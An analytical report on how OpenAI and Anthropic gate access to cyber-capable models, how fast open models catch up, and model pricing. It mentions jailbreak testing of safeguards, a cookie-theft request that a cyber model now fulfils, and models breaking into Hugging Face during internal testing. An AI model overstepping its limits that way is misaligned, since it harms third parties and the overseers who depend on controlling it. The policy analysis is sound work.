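Some things stay blocked for approved users too. Anthropic still applies its general usage policy to approved members in full. In May OpenAI listed credential theft, hiding from detection, keeping a secret foothold in a system, deploying malware and attacking third parties' systems as still blocked. But OpenAI's list is less firm than it looks. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), which the company published in August, gives the example of a request for a Mac program that gets around the system's password store and decrypts the cookies in the Chrome browser. Thieves use stolen cookies to get into other people's accounts.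 GPT-5.5-Cyber had refused the request, but OpenAI's newest cyber model would fulfil it. At the top tier, then, the difference between theft and a permitted test is mostly the owner's consent, which the model can't check.

### What verification restores and what it lets through

Suppose a model has 1,000,000 users, of whom 1 in 1,000 is malicious. A classifier blocks 95% of the malicious users and 5% of the legitimate ones. It then blocks 950 of the 1,000 malicious users and 49,950 of the 999,000 legitimate ones, so 98% of the 50,900 people it blocks are legitimate users.

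Verification can help because it uses information that the text of a request doesn't contain. Suppose every blocked user applies for verification, and the company approves 90% of the legitimate applicants and 4% of the malicious ones. The number of legitimate users still blocked falls from 49,950 to 4,995, while the number of attackers who can get the model's help rises from 50, whom the classifier missed, to 88. More than 1,100 legitimate users regain access for each additional attacker.

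These error rates are hypothetical, and the real ones could be quite different. The result also depends heavily on how many people apply. If only one in five of the wrongly blocked users applies, the company restores access for 8,991 of them and leaves 40,959 blocked. Determined attackers presumably all apply, so 38 still get in. A long form or a costly requirement can therefore cancel much of the benefit without deterring determined attackers.

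Attackers can also get access by stealing accounts. If thieves took over 1 in 1,000 of the 44,955 restored accounts, about 45 more attackers would get access, more than the 38 who fooled the company directly. This risk is the best justification for the strict login rules both companies impose on members.

Counting attackers also understates the risk, because an attacker with an approved account can do more than one who has slipped a single request past a classifier. The looser safeguards apply to all of the attacker's requests until the company notices. A mistaken approval therefore does more harm at a higher tier, so it makes sense to require more proof from applicants there.

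### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI started the programme in February 2026 with automated identity checks for individuals and a limited arrangement for organisations that wanted more permissive models, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. In April it added higher tiers. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), it announced an expansion to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams. Users in the highest tiers could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses fewer requests and can examine compiled software for flaws without its source code.

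GPT-5.5-Cyber followed in May as a limited preview for people who defend critical infrastructure. OpenAI trained it mainly to be more willing to help with security work, and did not expect it to beat the ordinary GPT-5.5 on every security test.

In August the company divided the programme into the two tiers it still uses. Daybreak Blue offers general models with looser safeguards, for work such as malware analysis and responding to break-ins. Daybreak Red adds models trained specifically for cybersecurity, for work such as penetration testing, in which a company hires people to attack its own systems. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that defenders had been complaining of high refusal rates across all the leading models.

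OpenAI compared the access tiers by sending the models requests for advanced offensive work, such as linking several exploits together or getting past a login. GPT-5.6 Sol, the public model at the time, completed 1.5% of the requests, and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which only Red members could use, completed 95.0%, compared with 57.3% for GPT-5.5-Cyber.

The tiny gap between the public and Blue is surprising, because OpenAI says that Blue removes the system-level filters. Evidently the model's trained refusals, which Blue leaves in place, stopped nearly all of these requests. The test covered only the most aggressive kind of work. A penetration tester would gain almost nothing from Blue, but it may help a good deal with malware analysis and similar tasks.

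Red members benefit more from a model that refuses less than from one that is more skilled. GPT-5.6-Cyber was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at turning known flaws into working attacks. It did worse when OpenAI asked both models to find and report flaws in a body of code, and GPT-5.6 Sol also did better on a harder attack test under the standard limits. The public model therefore already has much of the ability, and the tiers mostly decide who may use it. Anyone who found a reliable way around the public model's refusals would probably have most of what Red members have.

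The looser safeguards don't apply to every model. At the end of November 2026, OpenAI set them as follows.

| Model | Public | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Looser | Looser |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard, unless the user's organisation also has Red approval | Looser |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard | Looser |
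| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Access |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Access only with a further approval |

Blue members thus get looser safeguards on somewhat older models, but the same safeguards as everyone else on the newest ones. OpenAI's reason is probably Astra's jump in ability. In *Path to Astra*, published in September, the company rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to get that rating. A Critical model, given the right tools, can find unknown flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

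GPT-6 Cyber, released in November, effectively has its own tier. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that OpenAI at first limited it to a small number of approved customers, out of concern that it could make cyberattacks much more powerful if misused. Organisations need Red approval and then separate approval for this model, and they can use it through OpenAI's programming interface only from approved internet addresses.

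On 1 December OpenAI announced the next version, GPT-6.2 Cyber. Eligible customers will get it early, but OpenAI had not given a date or price for wider release, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI发布GPT-6.2 Cyber，瞄准网络安全市场* (2026). The same day, OpenAI (2026) opened GPT-6 Cyber to eligible customers of Amazon's cloud service, again through Red.

The programme has grown quickly. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak* reported that by September 2026 thousands of defenders in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using it. These include security companies, defence organisations and law enforcement agencies. That is large for a vetted programme, but it includes everyone in Blue, and the number with access to the strongest models must be much smaller.

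Vetting people also doesn't deal with misalignment, where the model itself does something its user never wanted. OpenAI acknowledges that models running with reduced safeguards can cause harm this way as well as through misuse. No identity check would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI therefore advises members to run security work in closed environments and to let an automated reviewer check risky actions before the model takes them. The *GPT‑6 Cyber* announcement describes the model as trained to stay within the scope that researchers set.

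### Anthropic's split between Fable and Mythos

Anthropic, by contrast, started with a restricted release. In April 2026 it judged Claude Mythos Preview too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to release widely, and offered it only through Project Glasswing, to organisations that secure the world's most important software. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) put the number of organisations with access at about 40. Anthropic wanted to give them time to find and repair flaws before models of similar ability became generally available or reached criminals.

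In early June, Anthropic expanded access to more than 200 companies and governments, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*. A few days later it released its strongest class of model in two versions. The general public got Claude Fable 5, which has protections that catch some high-risk requests in cybersecurity and biology, while only those who already had the restricted preview got Claude Mythos 5.

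When Fable 5's protections flag a request, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead. Users whose requests are wrongly flagged therefore lose less than they would if their requests were refused. This matters because Anthropic deliberately made the protections conservative at launch and expected them to divert some legitimate security work.

A biologist whose request triggers the same protections gets the same substitute, and the Cyber Verification Program doesn't help because it is for security professionals. Tiered access would also be harder to justify for the most dangerous biology, where admitting a single dishonest applicant could be disastrous.

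In August Anthropic added a way to share Mythos without letting users talk to it. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), the company argues that most of the danger comes from direct access, because a malicious user can try to steer the model. A malicious user who receives only a suggested patch or a security alert has much less to work with. Customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can have Mythos 5 scan their code through a tool called Claude Security, which returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes. Anthropic is also working with security companies to build the model into their products.

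Giving customers a list of the flaws in their code, instead of access to the model, is a sound idea, but it works best for repairs. An attacker could use the same list to find weak points, so the scan is safe only if the customer owns the code. People who study malware or test defences still need the model itself, because they have to ask follow-up questions.

Anthropic widened its Cyber Verification Program in October. The program used to offer one level of access to the company's Opus and Sonnet models. It now has three tiers, called Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access, and all of them include Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. Applicants fill out one form, and Anthropic assigns the highest tier that the information supports. It aims to reply within seven business days. Members of Glasswing move to Specialized Access and don't need a new approval for current models.

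### Who can get in

In April, OpenAI was expected to admit thousands of verified individuals and Anthropic a few dozen organisations. By December, individuals could in some respects get more from Anthropic. A freelance researcher whom Anthropic approves for Defense Access can use Mythos 5.1. At OpenAI the same researcher can apply only for Blue, which gives no access to the specialised cyber models and no looser safeguards on GPT-6.2. The two offers aren't strictly comparable, because the researcher would still face more blocks at Anthropic than a Red Team member does. Both companies reserve their upper tiers for organisations, although OpenAI has made a few exceptions.

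OpenAI requires individuals to have an eligible paid plan, and Anthropic offers them Defense Access only "on a paid plan". A payment record might help a little to confirm someone's identity, but the companies check identity separately, and a serious attacker can afford a subscription. The rule mostly affects volunteers who maintain free software and students learning security. On Anthropic's Pro plan, there is a charge for using Mythos 5.1 on top of the subscription.

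OpenAI's login rules are stricter than most banks'. An individual must be at least 18, pass an identity check and own a physical security key, a small device that proves at login that the right person is present. OpenAI turns off passwords and text-message codes for these accounts. Someone who loses every key and every recovery code may lose the account for good. Organisations follow separate rules, and in May OpenAI let them certify that their own login system resists phishing, which uses fake login pages and messages to steal login details.

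Anthropic is making a similar change by requiring members with Defense Access to adopt a phishing-resistant login method and stop using API keys, the long passwords a program uses to identify itself to another, by 15 December 2026. Until then, their keys expire every seven days.

Both companies also want to see what members do. Some business customers have a zero data retention agreement, under which the AI company doesn't store their requests or the model's answers. That protects trade secrets and patient records, but it prevents the company from reviewing a week of requests that look harmless individually. Anthropic therefore requires data retention in its programme. At OpenAI, approval doesn't include zero retention, and a customer that already has it must set up a separate safety-processing system before using GPT-6 Cyber.

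Organisations that already have a retention exemption for Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models can join without storing data. Anthropic also plans to let eligible organisations keep the records in cloud storage that they control. This would be a good compromise if Anthropic could still examine the records after a warning. In the meantime, the exception favours customers who negotiated an exemption earlier, who are unlikely to be small. A hospital that can't store its requests with Anthropic may have to go without access or use an open model on its own machines.

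Anthropic also sets out why it might turn an organisation down:

- its main business is not defence
- Anthropic can't confirm who it is or what it does
- the laws where it operates might allow someone to divert or demand its access
- it mainly serves military, intelligence or law enforcement customers
- it has applied for a tier whose requirements it doesn't meet

OpenAI weighs identity, risk, the intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". It adds that buying its services doesn't guarantee approval.

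Approval can be withdrawn. An individual who switches off the required login protections can lose access and must then repeat the identity check, with no guarantee of approval. OpenAI once found a technical fault in its own verification process and removed access from the affected Blue accounts. It apologised and invited the users to reapply, but did not guarantee that they would regain access. Losing access in the middle of an attack is a serious problem for a defender, who may have done nothing to cause it.

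### Companies as gatekeepers

The main political objection to tiered access is that it lets private companies decide who can defend themselves well. Axios made this objection in June 2026, arguing that security firms had long competed on talent and data but now also depend on AI companies to grant them access to models. Organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview. Axios added that selective access benefits the companies commercially because they can keep dangerous abilities away from criminals and still sell them to approved customers.

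OpenAI had answered much of this in April, when it wrote that it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It promised clear, objective criteria such as identity checks, and more automation over time, so that access would depend less on individual judgement. In June it added in *Daybreak securing the world* that defensive capabilities "should not be concentrated in the hands of a few". Anthropic says it wants to get advanced capabilities to defenders "as widely as we responsibly can".

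OpenAI's answer is convincing for the lower tier. People can check whether they have a paid plan, a security key and an identity document, and they don't need a contact at the company to apply. The answer is much weaker higher up, because a lone consultant can't apply for Red, and the "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem" is not an objective criterion. A famous security vendor will meet it more easily than an unknown one.

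Anthropic's record is better evidence that early favouritism can be temporary. It expanded access from about 40 organisations to more than 200 in two months, and within six months approved individuals could use a Mythos model. OpenAI has also admitted far more members, but it has kept its newest models for the upper tier. If each new generation of models goes first to a small group, large organisations may always have newer models than everyone else, even if others get each one later.

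There is a good reason to admit the makers of very widely used software first, because their early access benefits many people who don't have access themselves. OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code, and Google repaired the vulnerability. Everyone who updates Chrome benefits from that repair. The same argument doesn't extend to every big company. Newsroom America's *OpenAI and AWS Expand Partnership With Cyber Models on Bedrock* (2026) mentions that JPMorgan Chase is using OpenAI's cyber models to test its defences, but the direct benefit there is to the bank and its customers.

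The companies also reply that smaller organisations can benefit through intermediaries. In *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), OpenAI names partners, including Accenture, IBM, KPMG, Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, that can use its cyber models in work for their own customers. Those customers get the findings and repairs without having access to the models. This may be better for a small hospital than having the model itself, since the hospital probably has nobody with the time or training to use it.

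But the hospital has to pay a firm that OpenAI has approved, and a small security firm without approval will find it hard to compete for that work. Anthropic's rules also give some companies a head start. In August, Anthropic was already working with partners to build Mythos 5 into their products. In October, another company that wanted to build such a product could only register its interest, because Anthropic wasn't yet reviewing applications. Anthropic did accept applications from members who wanted to use the model on customers' behalf and deliver only finished work.

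OpenAI and Anthropic also sell security tools, so some of the firms they vet are their competitors. This doesn't prove that either has rejected anyone for commercial reasons, and the many security vendors among OpenAI's partners suggest otherwise. The membership figures count only approvals, so testing the charge of favouritism would require knowing which applicants were rejected and how large they were.

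When an identity check fails, OpenAI's support staff can't overrule the result or explain why it failed. There is a case for some secrecy, since a detailed explanation would help attackers pass next time. But someone independent of the company could reconsider refusals while the checks stay secret.

Anthropic and the US government review in depth each organisation that applies for Specialized Access, the company's highest tier, and Anthropic works with officials to expand the number eligible in the United States and abroad. Sharing the decision reduces the company's discretion, and officials may know things about an applicant that Anthropic doesn't. But it replaces the worry about corporate favouritism with one about political favouritism, especially for foreign applicants.

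The two companies also disagree about which organisations to trust. Anthropic is more cautious about those that primarily serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because they might pass capabilities on or use them for other purposes. OpenAI's members include defence organisations and law enforcement agencies. Both positions are defensible, since these agencies protect important systems and some of them also break into other people's. An identity check cannot settle who counts as a defender, so a company that decides this is making a political judgement.

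## Holding a model back for a time

Vetting stops working once someone else publishes an equally capable model, because anyone Anthropic or OpenAI has turned away can download that one instead. A restriction on a dangerous capability therefore lasts only for the catch-up time, which runs from the restricted model's first use until someone else makes an equally capable model freely available. The benefit of the delay is whatever defenders repair in that time.

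Companies can use this period deliberately through staged release, giving a model to a few users first and to the public later. When OpenAI staged GPT-2's release in 2019, it mostly watched for misuse. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, had the more definite purpose of giving defenders a head start.

### How long a lead lasts

The newest estimate comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), Barry reported that GLM-5.3, the strongest open model on the group's cybersecurity index, scored as high as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. The index combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test how well a model builds exploits, into one score per model.

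In July, UK AISI measured open models as four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The institute gave each model five attempts at 70 short hacking tasks, and the open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it. On a long simulated attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a closed model nearly seven months older. The institute treats this result as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations.

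The gap is smaller across all subjects combined. Epoch AI found that the lag on its general index averaged four months from January to May 2026, and its *Open-weight models* lists an October 2025 estimate of about three months.

These figures may understate the lag. Epoch AI warns that developers of open models seem to tune them more aggressively for benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't train on. However, UK AISI may have overstated the lag, because it made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, as a determined attacker would.

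An average over many tests can also hide how good a model is at the one skill that worried the company. If GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind in August, it was level with the best closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. Anthropic's own exploit tests put it closer to Mythos Preview. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit for known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview in 56. On a second test, which required taking full control of a program, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% of tasks and Mythos Preview on 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had scored zero.

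Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights on 28 August, less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. Open models therefore probably took about five months to catch up at building exploits, even though they still trailed in cybersecurity overall. A company planning a delay would be wise to base its length on how long open models take to catch up in the particular skill it fears.

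### What a lead is worth

A simple model illustrates how much a lead can achieve, though its numbers are not estimates. Suppose defenders fix about 22% of the remaining broken systems each month, so that the share repaired after t months is 1 − e^(−t/4) and the average wait for a repair is four months. With a six-month lead, defenders will have repaired 78% of systems when attackers catch up, compared with 53% for a three-month lead.

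Slow repair greatly changes the result. The table below also includes a case with an average wait of 12 months, and one in which repair takes four months on average but begins only after a two-month queue, because someone has to check each flaw before telling the people who can fix it.

| Lead | Four-month average repair | Twelve-month average repair | Four-month repair after a two-month queue |
|---|---|---|---|
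| 3 months | 53% | 22% | 22% |
| 6 months | 78% | 39% | 63% |
| 12 months | 95% | 63% | 92% |

If repairs take 12 months on average, defenders would need an 18-month lead to reach 78%, far longer than any of the estimates above. Only the ratio of lead to repair time matters in this model, so halving the repair time has the same effect as doubling the lead. A company can fund repairs, but it has little control over how fast its rivals work.

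The model overstates the protection from a delay in one respect, because attackers look for the systems that are still unrepaired. If an organisation depends on ten programs and each independently has a 78% chance of being repaired, the chance that all ten are repaired is 8%.

A fix also protects people only once they have installed it. Developers of open-source software often publish a fix before users receive the update, and the fix shows attackers where the flaw is. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) used the AI model GLM-5.3 to turn fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped into working attacks on six recent releases of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 of computing each. Once attackers have such a model, users waiting for an update are in more danger than they were before the flaw was found.

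### What defenders finished

By 22 May, about 50 partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had fixed, so Mozilla's figure is the best evidence that early access led to fixes.

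The record is much fuller for open-source software, which Anthropic scanned itself. By the same date it had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the volunteers and companies who maintain these projects, of which they had patched 75. Anthropic wrote that serious bugs took two weeks to patch on average, but that average presumably counts only the bugs already patched. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they couldn't keep up.

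Anthropic (2026) also keeps a public count of flaws at every severity. By 2 November its models had found 37,966 possible flaws. Anthropic and its contractors had reported 5,087 of them, and maintainers had patched 629, about 12% of those reported.

That percentage understates the speed of repair because many of the reports were recent, so an earlier count is a fairer test. Openwall (2026), which hosts a mailing list on open-source security, recorded 1,596 reported flaws and 97 patches by 22 May. Even if all 629 patches had gone to those first 1,596 flaws, maintainers would have fixed only 39% of them more than five months later. In the illustrative model, that means an average repair time of about 11 months or longer, so the slow column of the table is more realistic for open-source projects.

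Both parts of this comparison are uncertain. Anthropic learns of some patches only by searching for them, so it probably misses a few. It also sent maintainers 3,225 reports without an outside check, and some may be false alarms that nobody will patch.

If many of the flaws are minor, maintainers may be leaving them unfixed for good reasons. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026), of the security company VulnCheck, found that Claude had rated 91.5% of findings high or critical, while the maintainers had rated 51.3% of the same findings that way. Garrity also found that Anthropic's detailed ledger listed 202 fixed flaws, while its summary gave 421.

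After the May report, the security writer Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. Anthropic now publishes details once the time allowed for a repair has passed, which partly answers the second complaint. The first still holds for open-source projects, whose volunteers already had more reports than they could handle, but companies that could repair their own code made good use of the head start.

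Anthropic wrote in May that checking and patching had become the bottleneck. On 21 August it announced a $35 million fund for open-source security, a week before Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. The fund provides credits for using Claude, which can help people write patches but don't directly pay volunteers for the hours they spend reviewing patches.

### Whether the delay kept anything from attackers

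Withholding Mythos Preview protected nobody if public models could already find the same flaws. Fort argued something close to this in April in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. His company, AISLE, sells a competing security system. He isolated the relevant code for flaws that Anthropic had advertised and gave it to small, cheap models, most of them open. All eight recognised the best-known flaw, in the operating system FreeBSD, but only one fully worked out a subtler flaw in OpenBSD.

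Fort then repeated the FreeBSD test with the repaired code, after a reader pointed out that one model still reported a flaw in it. Only one of six models recognised the repaired version every time. The others would have sent maintainers false alarms at least some of the time.

Giving a model the right few lines of code removes much of the difficulty of finding a flaw, because a real project may have hundreds of thousands of files. Fort acknowledges that the experiments don't show open models finding and exploiting the flaw on their own. But his results suggest that a skilled team with good tools could do a lot of defensive work without Mythos, and that the delay therefore set such teams back less than it seemed to. Mozilla's experience is better evidence of what the restricted model added, although Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time.

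OpenAI posed a stronger challenge when it released GPT-5.5 to customers on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic's announcement. The Decoder reported that the UK's AISI had found GPT-5.5 performed on a par with Mythos Preview. In later tests, a newer version of Mythos Preview did somewhat better than GPT-5.5. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer version completed a 32-step simulated attack in six of ten attempts, while GPT-5.5 did so in three. The newer version also completed a second simulation that no model had finished before.

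GPT-5.5 did not end the catch-up time, because OpenAI's safeguards still limited public access to its hacking skills. But from late April, Anthropic's restriction could keep such skills from the public only as well as OpenAI's filters did.

### Anthropic's forecast

In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, published on 2 June 2026, Anthropic said it expected many other AI companies to have models of the same class within six to twelve months, and warned that they could release them without safeguards against misuse. The first such release came less than three months later. On 29 September, Fasano and colleagues wrote that comparable models "have now arrived", citing GLM-5.3.

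The forecast could still prove technically right, since it concerned many companies and the period it covered began only in December 2026. But defenders need to know when the first open model will arrive, because every attacker can use it. A forecast about the typical rival will nearly always overestimate how long defenders have.

### What everyone else gave up

The public waited nine weeks for a Mythos-class model, until Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. In the meantime, people outside the programme went without a better model for programming and research, although the danger lay mainly in hacking. Delay is crude because it withholds the whole model, not just its dangerous abilities.

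On 2 June Anthropic wrote that it had not yet developed safeguards strong enough for a general release and that, to its knowledge, nobody else had either. A week later it said its new safeguards were robust enough. It reported that outside testers had spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the safeguards on any request, and had found none. The UK institute had made progress towards one in a brief test. The safeguards may well have been ready, but nobody outside the company could have predicted the date from what it had published.

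Defenders outside the programme lost more. Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools, but it had admitted about 200 organisations. The rest benefited when a partner fixed software they also used, but could not use the model on their own code.

The repair model can include them. Suppose, for illustration, that insiders look after 60% of all systems and outsiders can't start repairs until attackers catch up. A six-month lead then leaves 47% of all systems repaired, compared with 78% if everyone had access from the start. If vetted outsiders get access after three months, the total rises to 68%. Widening access halfway through therefore achieves nearly as much as giving everyone access immediately, provided the vetting works.

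Anthropic widened access late by this standard. Its Mythos 5 code scans for business customers began only on 21 August, one week before GLM-5.3's weights appeared, and the wider verification program followed in October. Before the scans began, these customers had already used the public model Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, by late May.

### The gap between the company and the public

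A company that holds a model back usually keeps using it. Critics object that every month of delay widens the gap between the best AI that exists and the best AI that outsiders can examine. The public gets less warning of what is coming, and the company can use the stronger model to speed up its own research, including research on the next model.

In June, for example, Anthropic reported that its own protein experts had used Mythos 5 to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold. The same day, it launched Fable 5, which passed most biology and chemistry questions to a weaker model. Anthropic promised selected biomedical researchers access, which its own scientists already had.

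The reply is that internal use is much safer than release. A company knows its staff and can monitor them, whereas publishing a dangerous model to keep the public informed would also give it to criminals. A company can also tell the public about a model without giving them access to it. Anthropic described Mythos Preview's abilities in April and let the UK institute test it, so the public learned far more from the restricted release than it would have if Anthropic had used the model only internally and said nothing.

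This is a good answer to the worry about warning as long as the company keeps publishing results, because a single report soon goes out of date. The newer version of Mythos Preview that the institute tested did markedly better than the first. It is a weaker answer to the worry about power, because reading about a tenfold speed-up doesn't give a university laboratory the speed-up. It also doesn't deal with accidents, such as when models broke into Hugging Face during OpenAI's internal testing. A company that considers a model too dangerous for outsiders should at least have to explain why its own use is safe.

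### When a restriction should end

An expiry condition would state in advance what ends a restriction. The obvious trigger is an open model catching up with the restricted one, because after that the restriction keeps the model from defenders while attackers have an equivalent. A usable condition would name a test, a score, someone independent to run the test and a latest date. For example, a company could promise to give every verified defender access within 14 days of an outside institute finding that an open model reaches 80% of the restricted model's score on a named exploit test. Otherwise, it would give them access after nine months unless it published reasons for an extension.

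GLM-5.3's 50 successful exploits are 89% of Mythos Preview's 56, so an independent test with the same result would have met this condition. The time limit should run from the first internal use, because the company begins to benefit then. Each successor would need its own time limit. Anthropic moved its partners from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 in June, and a condition tied only to the older model could lapse without giving outsiders a current model.

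The drawback of automatic expiry is that the most careless developer in the world would decide when everyone else's restrictions end. That is tolerable if expiry opens the model only to verified defenders and leaves the public safeguards in place. It would be a poor rule for models that can help design pathogens, because a second source of that capability would only increase the danger.

In 2026, the closest example of a restriction with an expiry date was Z.ai's two-week delay in releasing GLM-5.3's weights, which ended on schedule. In the illustrative model, two weeks is enough to repair about 11% of systems.

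Anthropic said it would release Mythos-class models generally once it had strong enough safeguards, but it gave no date and judged for itself when they were strong enough. It gave no such condition for the unblocked version. When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic's Dianne Penn said there was no clear timeline for extending Mythos 5 to more vetted users, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). OpenAI also gave no date for wider release of GPT-6.2 Cyber. Neither company appears to have promised to end a restriction when a rival's open model catches up.

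## Prices, free use and usage limits

Once a company releases a model to everyone, who benefits depends largely on price. Each answer costs the company money because it takes up time on expensive chips. The company can therefore offer free use only if it has another way to fund it, and it has to decide how much each free user may have. In June 2026 Altman and Pachocki wrote that OpenAI's central question was how to make advanced AI "abundant, affordable, safe, useful", but they named no price.

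### What a free account leaves out

Free accounts usually get a smaller model and lower usage limits. Free users of Google's Gemini app get Flash-Lite, a model built to be cheap to run. The $4.99 monthly plan adds the better Flash model and doubles the usage limits. The $19.99 plan includes Gemini 4 Argon, the first of Google's two flagship models, and has four times the free limits. Gemini 4 Carbon, the strongest model, is available on plans starting at $99.99. The top plan costs $199.99 and allows 20 times as much use as the $19.99 plan, or about 80 times as much as a free account.

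OpenAI and Anthropic also reserve their best public models for paying customers. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the model is available on the paid Pro, Max, Ultra, Team and Enterprise plans. Yotta Labs (2026), which sells computing services, reported in October that ChatGPT included GPT-6 Astra only on the $100 and $200 plans and on business plans. So someone paying OpenAI or Google $20 a month did not get the company's strongest model.

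How much this matters depends on the task. A small model can probably explain a medical bill well enough. The gap is wider for long jobs such as building software, which is also work people can sell.

Free users may also give up some privacy. Google lets developers try some models for free, but it uses what they submit to improve its products, which it does not do with paid use. A clinic building a tool for patient records would be unwise to accept those terms, even on a small budget.

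Advertising can also fund free use. Advertisers pay more to reach people who have more to spend, so adverts raise the most money where users can most easily afford a subscription. An AI company that depends on advertising might therefore offer generous free use in rich countries and much less elsewhere, unless it chose to subsidise free use in poorer ones.

### The price of a token

Developers who build products on a model usually pay by the token, a piece of a word, at prices quoted per million tokens. Tokens the model writes cost several times more than tokens it reads. *Google Doubles Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon Prices as Introductory Rates End* (Faisal, 2026) gives a typical step for an AI coding agent as 20,000 tokens read and 5,000 written. The table applies that example to the standard prices of several models in late November and early December 2026.

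| Model | Price per million tokens read | Price per million tokens written | Cost of one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | $8 | $40 | 36 cents |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | $8 | $40 | 36 cents |
| Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon (Google) | $4 | $20 | 18 cents |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | $4 | $20 | 18 cents |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | $2 | $10 | 9 cents |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, peak hours | $0.30 | $1.20 | 1.2 cents |
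| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, other hours | $0.15 | $0.60 | 0.6 cents |
| GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI) | $0.10 | $0.50 | 0.45 cents |

The Astra and Sol prices come from OpenAI's *Flagship models*, and the Luna price comes from Yotta Labs. The DeepSeek prices date from September and come from DeepakNess' *DeepSeek v4.1 Flash is here with a new price*. A small company whose product takes 10,000 such steps a month would pay $3,600 with Astra and $60 with DeepSeek outside peak hours.

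DeepSeek's model is the only one in the table with open weights, but OpenAI's Luna is even cheaper. Open weights do limit what DeepSeek can charge, since any hosting company can run the same model and charge less, whereas OpenAI alone decides what Luna will cost next year.

The table assumes that every model needs the same number of tokens, which is rarely true. Models write out reasoning before they answer, and Google charges for that reasoning at the higher rate. Anthropic cut the price per token by 20% when it replaced Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2, but CloudZero, a company that helps businesses track computing costs, reports that independent tests found the cost per task roughly doubled when the model worked at maximum effort. By contrast, OpenAI says in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that both models get better results on demanding tasks while writing fewer tokens.

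### Limits set by computing power

If people ask for more answers than a company's chips can produce, the company has to turn some people away, slow them down or charge more. Google's app limits how much computing a person uses rather than how many questions they ask, so a long or complicated request uses up more of the allowance. The allowance refills every five hours until the user reaches a weekly limit, after which they can wait or buy credits. OpenAI also limits its customers' usage. Altman and Pachocki's goal of letting everyone use AI "as much as they need" is therefore some way off.

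OpenAI also charges developers more for speed. Faster answers from GPT-6.2 cost twice the standard price, and the fastest service costs three times the standard price, rising to six times in March 2027. Developers willing to wait up to two hours pay 30% less, and those who can wait eight hours pay 40% less. These discounts are a sensible way to use idle chips, and they help anyone on a tight budget whose work isn't urgent, but they don't help a student who needs an answer during a lesson.

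DeepSeek charges by the time of day. It said it raised prices in August 2026 to allocate resources more reasonably, according to APIYI (2026), which resells access to AI models. Even the new off-peak price was higher than the old price. According to DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing*, prices double on weekdays from 01:00 to 04:00 and from 06:00 to 10:00 UTC (09:00 to 12:00 and 14:00 to 18:00 in Beijing). A developer in New York pays the lower price for the whole working day, while one in Nairobi pays double from 09:00 to 13:00. DeepSeek presumably set these hours to match demand in China, but they favour developers in the United States over those in East Africa.

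### A 20-dollar subscription on different incomes

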